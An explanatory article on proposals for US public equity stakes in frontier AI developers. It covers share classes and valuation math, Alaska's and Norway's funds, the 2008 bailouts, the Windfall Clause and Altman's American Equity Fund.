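# Government partnership with frontier AI developers: public equity stakes, sovereign wealth funds and the prospect of superintelligence

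## What a public stake in an AI company is

A public equity stake is a share of a company's ownership held by a government or by a fund acting for the public. Governments have held such stakes in oil companies, railways and banks for generations. By 2026 politicians and executives in the United States were arguing over whether the public should also own part of the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Most proposals treat ownership as one part of a wider partnership, in which the state also helps with data centers and electricity, agrees on safety rules with the companies and protects workers.

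Much of the interest in public stakes comes from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. No developer had announced such a system by December 2026. The prospect bears on ownership because most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages. If software did most of the mental work, more of the income would go to whoever owned the software, and people without shares would have a weak claim on that income.

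The US government uses a similar phrase, "Super Intelligence", much more broadly. Since 29 September 2026 it has been the government's official name for AI in general, including ordinary systems. The abbreviation SI has begun to appear in the press. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), for instance, "SI advances" means progress in today's AI.

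### What a share gives its owner

A share normally carries a claim on the company's profits, a vote at shareholder meetings, and a resale value. Investors in AI companies often get some of these without the others.

The claim on profits produces cash only when the company pays a dividend, and fast-growing companies usually keep their profits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends". A public fund that held only shares that paid no dividends would have to sell some of them or borrow to pay a citizen dividend, which is a regular payment to every eligible resident or citizen.

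The trillion-dollar figures in the news are based on resale value. A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. For a private company, the price comes from the latest funding round, in which a few investors buy a small part of the company. For a public company, it comes from daily trading on a stock exchange. The owners could not sell all their shares at that price in either case.

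The number of shares in a company depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026) equated that price with a value of $1.5 trillion. The price rose to $97 on the first day of trading, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a lower value of $1.3 trillion. The two figures probably count different shares. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), so it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options. It implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's figure implies about 13 billion, either the shares already issued or perhaps only some classes of them.

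The gap remained on 3 December. A Chinese market bulletin, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), valued Anthropic at $1.57 trillion, with shares at $118.86, while the French ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with shares at $122.14. Five percent of the company was worth $79 billion by the first valuation and $110 billion by the second, so a law or contract that promised the public "5 percent" would have to specify the share count.

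Going public means selling shares on an exchange for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The company keeps the money from any new shares it issues, but receives nothing from shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic (2026) reported in its closing statement that 1.127 billion shares were sold in its IPO, of which about 1.103 billion were new and about 24 million came from existing holders. The sale raised $93.5 billion, and $91.6 billion of that went to the company. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of new shares privately at the same price.

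Those partners bought non-voting shares. Companies can issue several classes of stock with different rights, and founders commonly do this to raise money without giving up control. In 2025, 41 percent of US IPOs had more than one class, up from about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

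### How a state can acquire shares

When a company issues new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Whether they also lose money depends on how much the new shareholder pays.

A company with 100 shares worth $1 each must issue about 5.26 new shares to give a public fund a 5 percent stake. Issuing only 5 would give the fund 5 of 105 shares, or 4.76 percent. In general, a company with *N* shares must issue *sN*/(1 − *s*) new ones to give the fund a fraction *s* of the company.

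If the fund pays nothing, the company is still worth $100, but that value is now spread over 105.26 shares, so each share falls from $1 to 95 cents. The fund's shares are worth $5 and the old owners' shares are worth $95. If the fund instead pays the full price of $5.26, the added cash makes the company worth $105.26, and each share is still worth $1. The old owners' stake drops from 100% to 95%, but they lose no money. Taxpayers have exchanged $5.26 in cash for $5.26 in shares.

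If the company later raises money by issuing 10 percent more shares, the fund's 5 percent stake shrinks to about 4.5 percent unless the fund buys some of the new shares.

States have six main ways to get shares, or share-like rights.

| Route | What happens | Who bears the cost | Does the state gain a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The state pays for new shares, or buys existing ones from their holders | Taxpayers, who receive an asset in return; existing owners as well if they or the company sell too cheaply | Yes, if the shares carry votes and the state does not sign them away |
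| Conversion of a grant | The state takes shares in return for money it had promised as a subsidy | Existing owners, who would otherwise have had the subsidy for nothing | As with a purchase |
| Warrant | The company gives the state a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now | Existing owners, but only if the share price rises above the fixed price | Not until the state uses the warrant |
| Donation | The company issues shares to a public fund for nothing, or a shareholder hands over some of its own | All existing owners if the shares are new; otherwise the donor alone | The donor decides, by choosing the class of share |
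| Stock-paid tax | A law obliges the company to settle a tax by handing over shares instead of cash | All existing owners | The law decides |
| Golden share | The company issues a special share that lets the state veto certain decisions | Existing owners, who lose some freedom of action and perhaps some resale value | A veto, usually without any claim on profits |

The warrant is the least familiar of these. In the example, suppose the state holds a warrant to buy 5.26 shares at $1 each. If the company grows from $100 to $300, the state pays $5.26 and receives 5 percent of a company now worth $305.26, or $15.26. Its gain is $10, which is 5 percent of the $200 growth. If the company shrinks instead, the state leaves the warrant unused and loses nothing. A warrant suits a government that wants part of a boom without putting money at risk, though it brings in nothing if AI companies' share prices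 turn out to reflect their future growth already.

A government that holds voting shares may promise to limit how it votes them. Its stake is passive if it has no board seats and does not vote its shares independently. The state then has an owner's financial interest but, at least on paper, hardly any of an owner's influence.

How the state acquires its stake also determines what legal authority it needs. The US government took its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* says a similar deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. A donation looks easier because it requires no appropriation or tax, but the government still needs legal authority to accept the shares, hold them and pass on the proceeds. The shares could go to the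 Treasury, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or individual households' accounts.

### Who owns the main US developers

OpenAI remains private. OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it said the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft roughly 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

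Those percentages have probably fallen. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026) and was valued that month at $852 billion (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026). If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors took about 14 percent, and the Foundation's stake would have fallen to roughly 22 percent if it bought no shares in the round.

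OpenAI's latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is less certain than Anthropic's. It comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg in November that investors had put in $11 billion, less than 1 percent of that valuation. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it cut both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The company filed for an IPO in June and now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

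Anthropic, which has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, shows that a large shareholding can carry little voting power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing, describes five classes of stock. Members of the public can buy Class A, which has one vote a share. Class N has the same economic rights but only the votes the law requires. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. Class E goes to employees other than the founders and lets them vote on a few matters.

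The remaining two classes have one share each, and neither has any claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing new stock cannot dilute those votes, and the share lapses only after that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

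The founders' economic share is comparatively small. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together have around 9 percent of the fully diluted total. A public fund with a twentieth of all Class A shares would cast about 2.5 percent of the votes, or none if it held Class N shares instead. Anthropic has already put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own benefit fund, a stake of about 5 percent of the company in October and closer to 4.7 percent after the IPO.

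The other three developers are part of larger businesses. SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's start-up xAI, belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta has traded publicly since 2012 and Google since 2004. Musk holds SpaceX shares with extra votes, as does Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to Weinberg and Pau's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, has a class of shares with ten votes each, through which its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes as of 2025.

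A stake in any of these three companies would also be a stake in rockets, advertising or web search, as well as AI. It could also overlap with other holdings, since an Alphabet shareholder indirectly owns part of Anthropic.

### Why ownership comes up alongside everything else

If founders can outvote a public fund at most of these companies, a government that wants influence over AI has to get it through law or agreement instead. This is one reason public ownership is rarely proposed alone. The proposed partnerships also cover infrastructure, safety and workers.

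The companies most need help with infrastructure. OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers by July 2026, according to a report that Deutscher cites, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spending on that scale depends on land, permits and grid connections, which governments control. Lenders might also want a backstop, which is a government promise to cover a company's debts or losses. The state wants to test powerful models for safety and perhaps delay them, while the companies want quick and predictable decisions. Elected politicians have to answer to workers, who want protection if AI takes over their tasks. The companies can offer shares in return for what they want from the government, without spending cash.

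Public ownership of an AI company can overlap with regulation and worker protection. When OpenAI suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its strongest models. Axios pointed out that holding the stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favor. Anthropic had linked ownership to worker protection by proposing a capital account for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

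Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in the same week that a US-led international forum should set AI standards. Axios saw this as a possible way for the government to invest without being as heavily involved in regulation.

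## Public funds and state shareholdings before AI: Alaska, Norway and the 2008 rescues

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state-owned investment fund since 1982. This dividend is the existing scheme most similar to the citizen dividends proposed for AI, and OpenAI modeled its 2026 offer of shares on it.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

The fund's money first came from oil on state land. In 1969 Alaska sold drilling leases for about $900 million, and legislators soon spent it. In 1976, with a pipeline under construction and far more money on the way, Alaskans voted 75,588 to 38,518 to amend the state constitution. The amendment puts at least 25 percent of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income into a permanent fund. The state can invest this principal and spend the earnings, but it cannot spend the principal itself without another amendment.

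For its first few years the fund held almost nothing but bonds, while legislators debated whether to make it a development bank, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. In 1980 they settled on an investment fund run by a separate corporation, whose six trustees were meant to limit politicians' influence. Oil now adds little to the fund. It held $91.9 billion in June 2026, having earned $10.1 billion over the year and received $535 million in mineral royalties, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

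The legislature first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982 because it denied newer residents equal treatment, so every eligible resident, adult or child, received the same $1,000. Later payments followed a formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The corporation added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21 percent of the total, and set aside half of that for residents in equal shares. Since 21 percent of five years' income is roughly one average year's, residents received about half of what the fund earned in a typical year.

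Alaska's dividend formula is still law, but politicians stopped following it in 2016. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the money for dividends from an estimated $1.362 billion to $696 million, and each resident received $1,022. A senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The court held that the constitution lets the state earmark money for the fund but not the fund's payouts. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

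Since 2018 the fund's earnings have also paid for public services. A separate rule limits the total withdrawal to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five completed fiscal years. For the year that began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, which allowed a withdrawal of $4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's general revenue.

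A small part of the withdrawal goes to dividends. The 2026 payment of $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, went to nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The basic $1,000 therefore cost about $600 million, or 15 percent of the $4.0 billion. Keithley (2026) estimates in *The Friday column* that the old formula would have paid roughly $3,900 a person. Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called cutting them "the most regressive tax ever proposed." A cut takes the same amount from every resident, which is a much larger share of a poor family's income.

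Most legislators think Alaska cannot afford the dividend set by the formula, as Bohrer reported in *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025). In 2025 they chose a $1,000 dividend so they could also spend more on schools. The yearly argument over the dividend has repeatedly brought the state close to a government shutdown, according to Brooks in *Candidates for governor differ on how to pay the Permanent Fund dividend* (2022).

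The savings are also at risk. A simple majority of legislators can spend the fund's accumulated earnings, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation warned in 2025. The 5 percent limit is only an ordinary law. In the 2026 fiscal year, the legislature skipped a transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal from inflation.

### Effects on work, poverty and spending

Economists have used the dividend to study whether regular cash payments make people work less. Nearly everyone in Alaska receives it, so the state has no comparison group of people who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) therefore compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, chosen to match Alaska's employment rate and workforce between 1977 and 1981. If the dividend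 changed how many people worked, employment in the real Alaska should have diverged from employment in the synthetic one after 1982.

Alaska's dividend did not reduce employment. From 1982 to 2014 the state's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points above the synthetic rate, an estimate of what it would have been without the dividend. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times with other states and other starting years, and about 94 percent of these comparisons gave a larger gap. The share of Alaskans working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent, and only 2 percent of the comparisons gave a gap that large. Married women accounted for much of the increase.

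The employment estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. That range easily includes the 1.7-point fall implied by research on lottery winners for payments of this size. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people did work less, but that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs for others. Their evidence is indirect. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn, which compared Alaskans with one another using family size and yearly changes in the dividend, found that larger payments did reduce working hours. That design would miss any jobs created by the extra spending, so both findings could be right.

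The average family received about $3,900 a year. That is too little to live on, so the results are weak evidence of what people would do with a dividend large enough to replace wages.

The evidence on poverty is clearer. Berman estimated in a 2018 article in *World Development* that the dividend had lowered the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives from about 28 percent to 22 percent. In another 2018 article, the economist Lorenz Kueng used bank and card transactions to track how people spent the money. They spent about a quarter of it on services and everyday goods within three months. Surprisingly, households with high incomes and plenty of savings spent the largest share, more than half. An earlier study by Chang-Tai Hsieh, based on household surveys, had found no jump in spending.

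### Norway's oil fund

Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, more than twenty times as much as Alaska's, and pays nothing to individuals. It received its first deposit in 1996. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns parts of the oil fields directly, and holds 67 percent of Equinor, the country's main oil company. The state's net income from all three goes into the fund.

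Since 2001 Norway's government has followed a guideline to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. It first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. It may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. Money from the fund covers almost 20 percent of the government's budget, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*. All of it goes through the budget, so there is no separate dividend for politicians to argue about.

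Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, holds small stakes in about 7,200 companies, which together amount to almost 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *About the fund*, it invests only abroad to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating. A useful side effect is that the government is rarely the main regulator of the companies in which the fund holds shares.

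Norway's fund votes its shares, but its votes seldom decide the outcome. In November 2025 it opposed a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. The fund held just over 1 percent of Tesla, and the package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

Parliament and the finance ministry set the fund's general rules, while the central bank chooses the investments and casts the fund's shareholder votes. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) describes the bank as acting "at arm's length from political authorities" on individual companies.

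Ethics rules have tested that distance. A council recommends which companies to exclude, such as tobacco firms, makers of nuclear weapons and businesses tied to serious human rights abuses, and the central bank decides. In November 2025 parliament suspended the process. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large US technology companies because of their work for Israel. A committee then reviewed the rules. In October 2026 it proposed letting the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026) and having the central bank do more of the follow-up with companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warned that the changes could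 weaken independent scrutiny of human rights.

### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Alaska and Norway bought small stakes in many companies. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government became the largest shareholder in a few companies because they were failing.

| Recipient | Public money | Largest stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | Up to $182 billion committed | 92 percent | Gain of $22.7 billion; last shares sold in 2012 |
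| General Motors | $49.5 billion | 61 percent | Loss of about $10.5 billion; last shares sold in 2013 |
| Citigroup | $45 billion | About 34 percent | Gain of about $12 billion; last common shares sold in 2010 |
| 707 banks in the main bank program, including Citigroup | $205 billion | Mostly non-voting preferred shares, plus warrants | About $227 billion returned |

The government tried to limit its influence over the companies it rescued. Three independent trustees held its first stake in AIG. At General Motors, the Treasury promised to vote only on directors and major transactions and to leave daily business to managers. But it had already pushed out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and it chose most of the new board.

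The Treasury had promised to be a passive owner, but that promise did not bind legislators, whom voters hold responsible for what a publicly owned company does. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, persuaded General Motors to delay closing a parts warehouse in his home state of Massachusetts. Congress also gave car dealers that the company had dropped a right to arbitration. After AIG paid $165 million in bonuses in March 2009, the House voted to tax such payments at 90 percent, but the bill never became law.

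The legal basis for the AIG stake was also uncertain. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares in return for its loan, but awarded the former shareholders nothing. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim, and it did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had the authority.

The gains in the table overstate how well taxpayers did because they ignore risk. In September 2008 Warren Buffett's company invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs for a 10 percent dividend and warrants on another $5 billion of shares. A month later the Treasury accepted a 5 percent dividend from the banks and warrants on shares worth only 15 percent of its investment. The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the first round of bank investments and guarantees cost taxpayers $21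 billion to $44 billion at the time, because the government paid more for its claims than they were worth. The rescue may still have been worthwhile, since it raised the value of the banks by about $130 billion.

The best evidence of government favoritism in the 2008 rescues concerns which banks received money. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2012 that banks with political connections were more likely to receive money from the main bank program, and that the investments in them did worse than the others. The claim that the government favored companies after it became a shareholder rests mainly on suspicion. In 2010, while the Treasury was the main shareholder in General Motors, safety regulators decided not to investigate an ignition fault in the company's cars that was later linked to 124 deaths. Ownership is a doubtful explanation, because the regulators had made the same decision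 in 2007, before the government owned any shares.

### Ownership without management

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade proposed public shareholding because he worried that automation would reduce the demand for labor and send most income to a few owners of capital. He sarcastically called this result a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise".

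Meade proposed that the state build up a large shareholding, eventually about half of the nation's capital, and pay the income to citizens as a "social dividend". Private managers would run the companies. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed what Britain did when it nationalized its coal mines and railways in the 1940s. The state took over their management then but had to compensate the owners with interest-bearing bonds, so much of the income still went to private investors.

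Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, turned the idea into a plan for the United States in 2018. A federal fund would gradually buy a broad range of assets. Every adult would own one share, which they could not sell, and receive an equal dividend. The money could come from existing public assets, borrowing or new taxes, including some that companies would pay in stock.

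Both plans depend on spreading investments widely. Meade and Bruenig wanted the public to own part of the whole economy and so benefit whichever companies did well.

### What carries over to AI

Alaska and Norway already had a claim to the oil, so they could turn a public resource into shares without any company having to give up equity. Shares in the AI developers already belong to founders, employees and investors, and a public fund would have to buy them, tax them or receive them as a gift.

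Such a fund would also start with shares in a handful of companies in one industry. It could sell some of them and buy others, as Norway does when it puts Equinor's dividends into foreign assets. But if the purpose is to protect people in case a few AI companies come to earn much of the world's income, selling early gives up some of that protection. Keeping the shares leaves the fund's dividend exposed to a crash. Averaging the fund's value over five years, as Alaska does, would slow the fall in payouts but not prevent it. If a fund lost half its value and did not recover, the permitted withdrawal would fall by 10 percent in the first year and by a total of 50 percent after five.

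Alaska's fund is also large relative to the state's population, holding about $124,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. A U.S. fund of the same size per person would need about $42 trillion, or 28 times Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public.

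## The first proposals for AI: sharing profits and state-led development, 2020 to 2024

In 2019 and 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI designed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any fortune they made from AI. They reasoned that developers might make this promise more readily while they were still unlikely to earn such a fortune. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed a compulsory tax instead. By 2024 other writers, who worried more about China and military power than about incomes, expected the US government to take charge of AI development.

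### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies sign a binding commitment to donate a rising share of their profits if those profits ever became a large fraction of gross world product. The thresholds are percentages of gross world product, so they would rise if AI made the world economy much larger. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level.

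| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away | The band in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total would be $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

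They found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent band. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of world output and would have owed nothing. Today the 20 percent rate would begin at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion, not far below Anthropic's total value when it went public. An AI developer could therefore become one of the world's most valuable companies without paying more than a token amount.

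The high thresholds kept the expected cost of the promise low. In a shorter version of the paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at about 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A rate of exactly 10 percent gives closer to $1 billion, which is still modest for a technology giant. The low expected cost also mattered legally, because US courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they approved it. A huge payment decades later would therefore not make the original promise improper.

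The same calculation is now a reason for companies not to sign the clause. If a company's directors gave the windfall a 20 percent chance and expected it to start in 2040, the expected cost of the same payments would be roughly $260 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer. No major developer is known to have signed.

### Objections to a voluntary pledge

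A company that signed would have strong reasons to try to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues addressed the obvious loopholes. The clause could count the profits of subsidiaries along with those of the parent. Selling the AI to a company outside the agreement would not help, because the sale price would itself count as profit. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal if the pledge was binding.

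In a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a deeper problem, arguing that a company earning $11 trillion a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's obligations. That figure is too high for the illustrative schedule, under which such a company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output. Even so, if the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by more than 100,000 to one. Leike doubted that any court case had tested a ratio much above 1,000 to one. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, the ratio was below that. McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two activists who spent about £30,000.

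One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since beyond some point hiring more lawyers doesn't change the evidence or the judge. That is probably true if the courts are honest, but O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a company this rich could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, but admitted that the rule of law depends on much more than a well-drafted contract.

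Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed. To reduce this risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that companies pay in non-voting shares instead of cash and keep the right to sell new shares with first claim on profits. New investors would then lose less to the clause, but the public's shares would rank behind theirs. They conceded that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment. A mathematical model by Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) gave a more hopeful result. In their simulated race to build transformative AI, companies joined the clause more often when the competition was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. Real developers have so far behaved differently from the simulated companies.

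Many people's first reaction was that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax could be more legitimate and easier to enforce, and they were willing to let a well-designed one replace the clause. They defended the clause mainly as more practical, because its supporters would need to persuade a few companies rather than a legislature. The pledged money could also be spent abroad, while a national tax would mostly help citizens of the winning company's home country, which was likely to be rich already.

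They also considered a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies. It could give people votes as well as dividends, and it would start working at once instead of waiting for a windfall. But meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, and boards could block a large buyer with a "poison pill", a defense that dilutes the stake of anyone who acquires more than a set percentage of the company. If the US government took shares instead of buying them, the owners could sue for compensation under the Constitution.

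### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI already had a rule with a similar purpose. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited how much each investor could earn and assigned everything above the limit to its nonprofit parent. According to OpenAI's announcement, first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and later investors negotiated their own limits. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied.

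In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Fortune (2025) reported in May 2025 that OpenAI planned to drop the cap altogether, and the company completed the change that October. In a letter printed in Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company*, Altman explained that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all mental work. He argued that ordinary stock made more sense with many strong competitors.

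The nonprofit gave up its claim on extreme returns and received ordinary shares and a warrant instead. The shares give it more if OpenAI is moderately successful but could give it much less if OpenAI is extremely successful. If a first-round investment of $10 million eventually returned $10 billion, the nonprofit would have received $9 billion of that under the cap. Now the investor would keep all of it, and the nonprofit would have only the return on its own shares. Altman's explanation covers how likely one company is to pull far ahead, but not who should be paid if one does.

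### The American Equity Fund

Altman had proposed something much broader in a March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. O'Keefe, who by then worked at OpenAI, was among those who reviewed the draft. Altman (2021) expected software to do more and more paid work, so he wanted to shift taxes from labor to companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the wealth.

Under the plan, every company above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value each year. Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of the land's value in cash. Both would go into an American Equity Fund, which would distribute cash and shares each year to every citizen over 18. Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. Citizens who owned shares would also want the companies to succeed.

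Altman estimated that after a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year, more than ten times what Alaska paid each resident in 2026. He started with US companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would then reduce their combined value by 15 percent, to $136 trillion. At a rate of 2.5 percent, the tax would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

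The estimate is generous in counting the value of all US companies, because the tax would exempt smaller ones. About $5,100 of the payment would come from land. The remaining $8,500 would arrive as shares, which people who needed the money for rent would have to sell.

Companies could pay the tax by issuing new shares, which would dilute every existing owner each year. After ten years the original owners would hold about 78 percent of a company, and after 28 years slightly less than half, if they bought none of the shares back. To limit this effect, Altman proposed keeping the tax well below the rate at which companies grow. If a company's value rose by 7 percent a year, the value of the original owners' stake would still rise by about 4 percent a year.

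Altman expected some companies to move abroad to escape the tax, and suggested applying it to any company that earned a large enough part of its revenue in America. Private companies with revenue above $1 billion could let the tax build up for a few years until they went public, or eventually pay it in cash. A constitutional amendment would limit the tax rates to stop voters from repeatedly raising their own payments. Recipients could not sell future payments or borrow against them. Altman thought it a "larger problem" that companies would be tempted to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, and offered no solution.

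The full rate would apply only after the economy had grown 50 percent from its size when the law passed. The most recent growth of that size had taken 13 years, though Altman expected AI to make it happen much sooner. Congress never took up the plan. Its main ideas returned in 2026. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance (Fortune, 2026), and a Senate bill sought a half share of the largest AI companies through a tax paid in stock.

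### A government project

Neither plan was meant to give the public control over AI. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately set that question aside, and any shares that companies donated under their clause would carry no votes. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would soon insist on control. He forecast that the leading US developers would merge into a national effort to build superintelligence, and that this effort would be under way by 2028 at the latest.

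Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence could make existing weapons obsolete, a lead of a few months might decide a war, and no government would leave such a technology to a start-up. He also thought private companies could not keep it from Chinese spies, because adequate security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centers on a scale only a state could manage. Finally, he argued that companies racing one another might neglect safety, whereas a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to pause.

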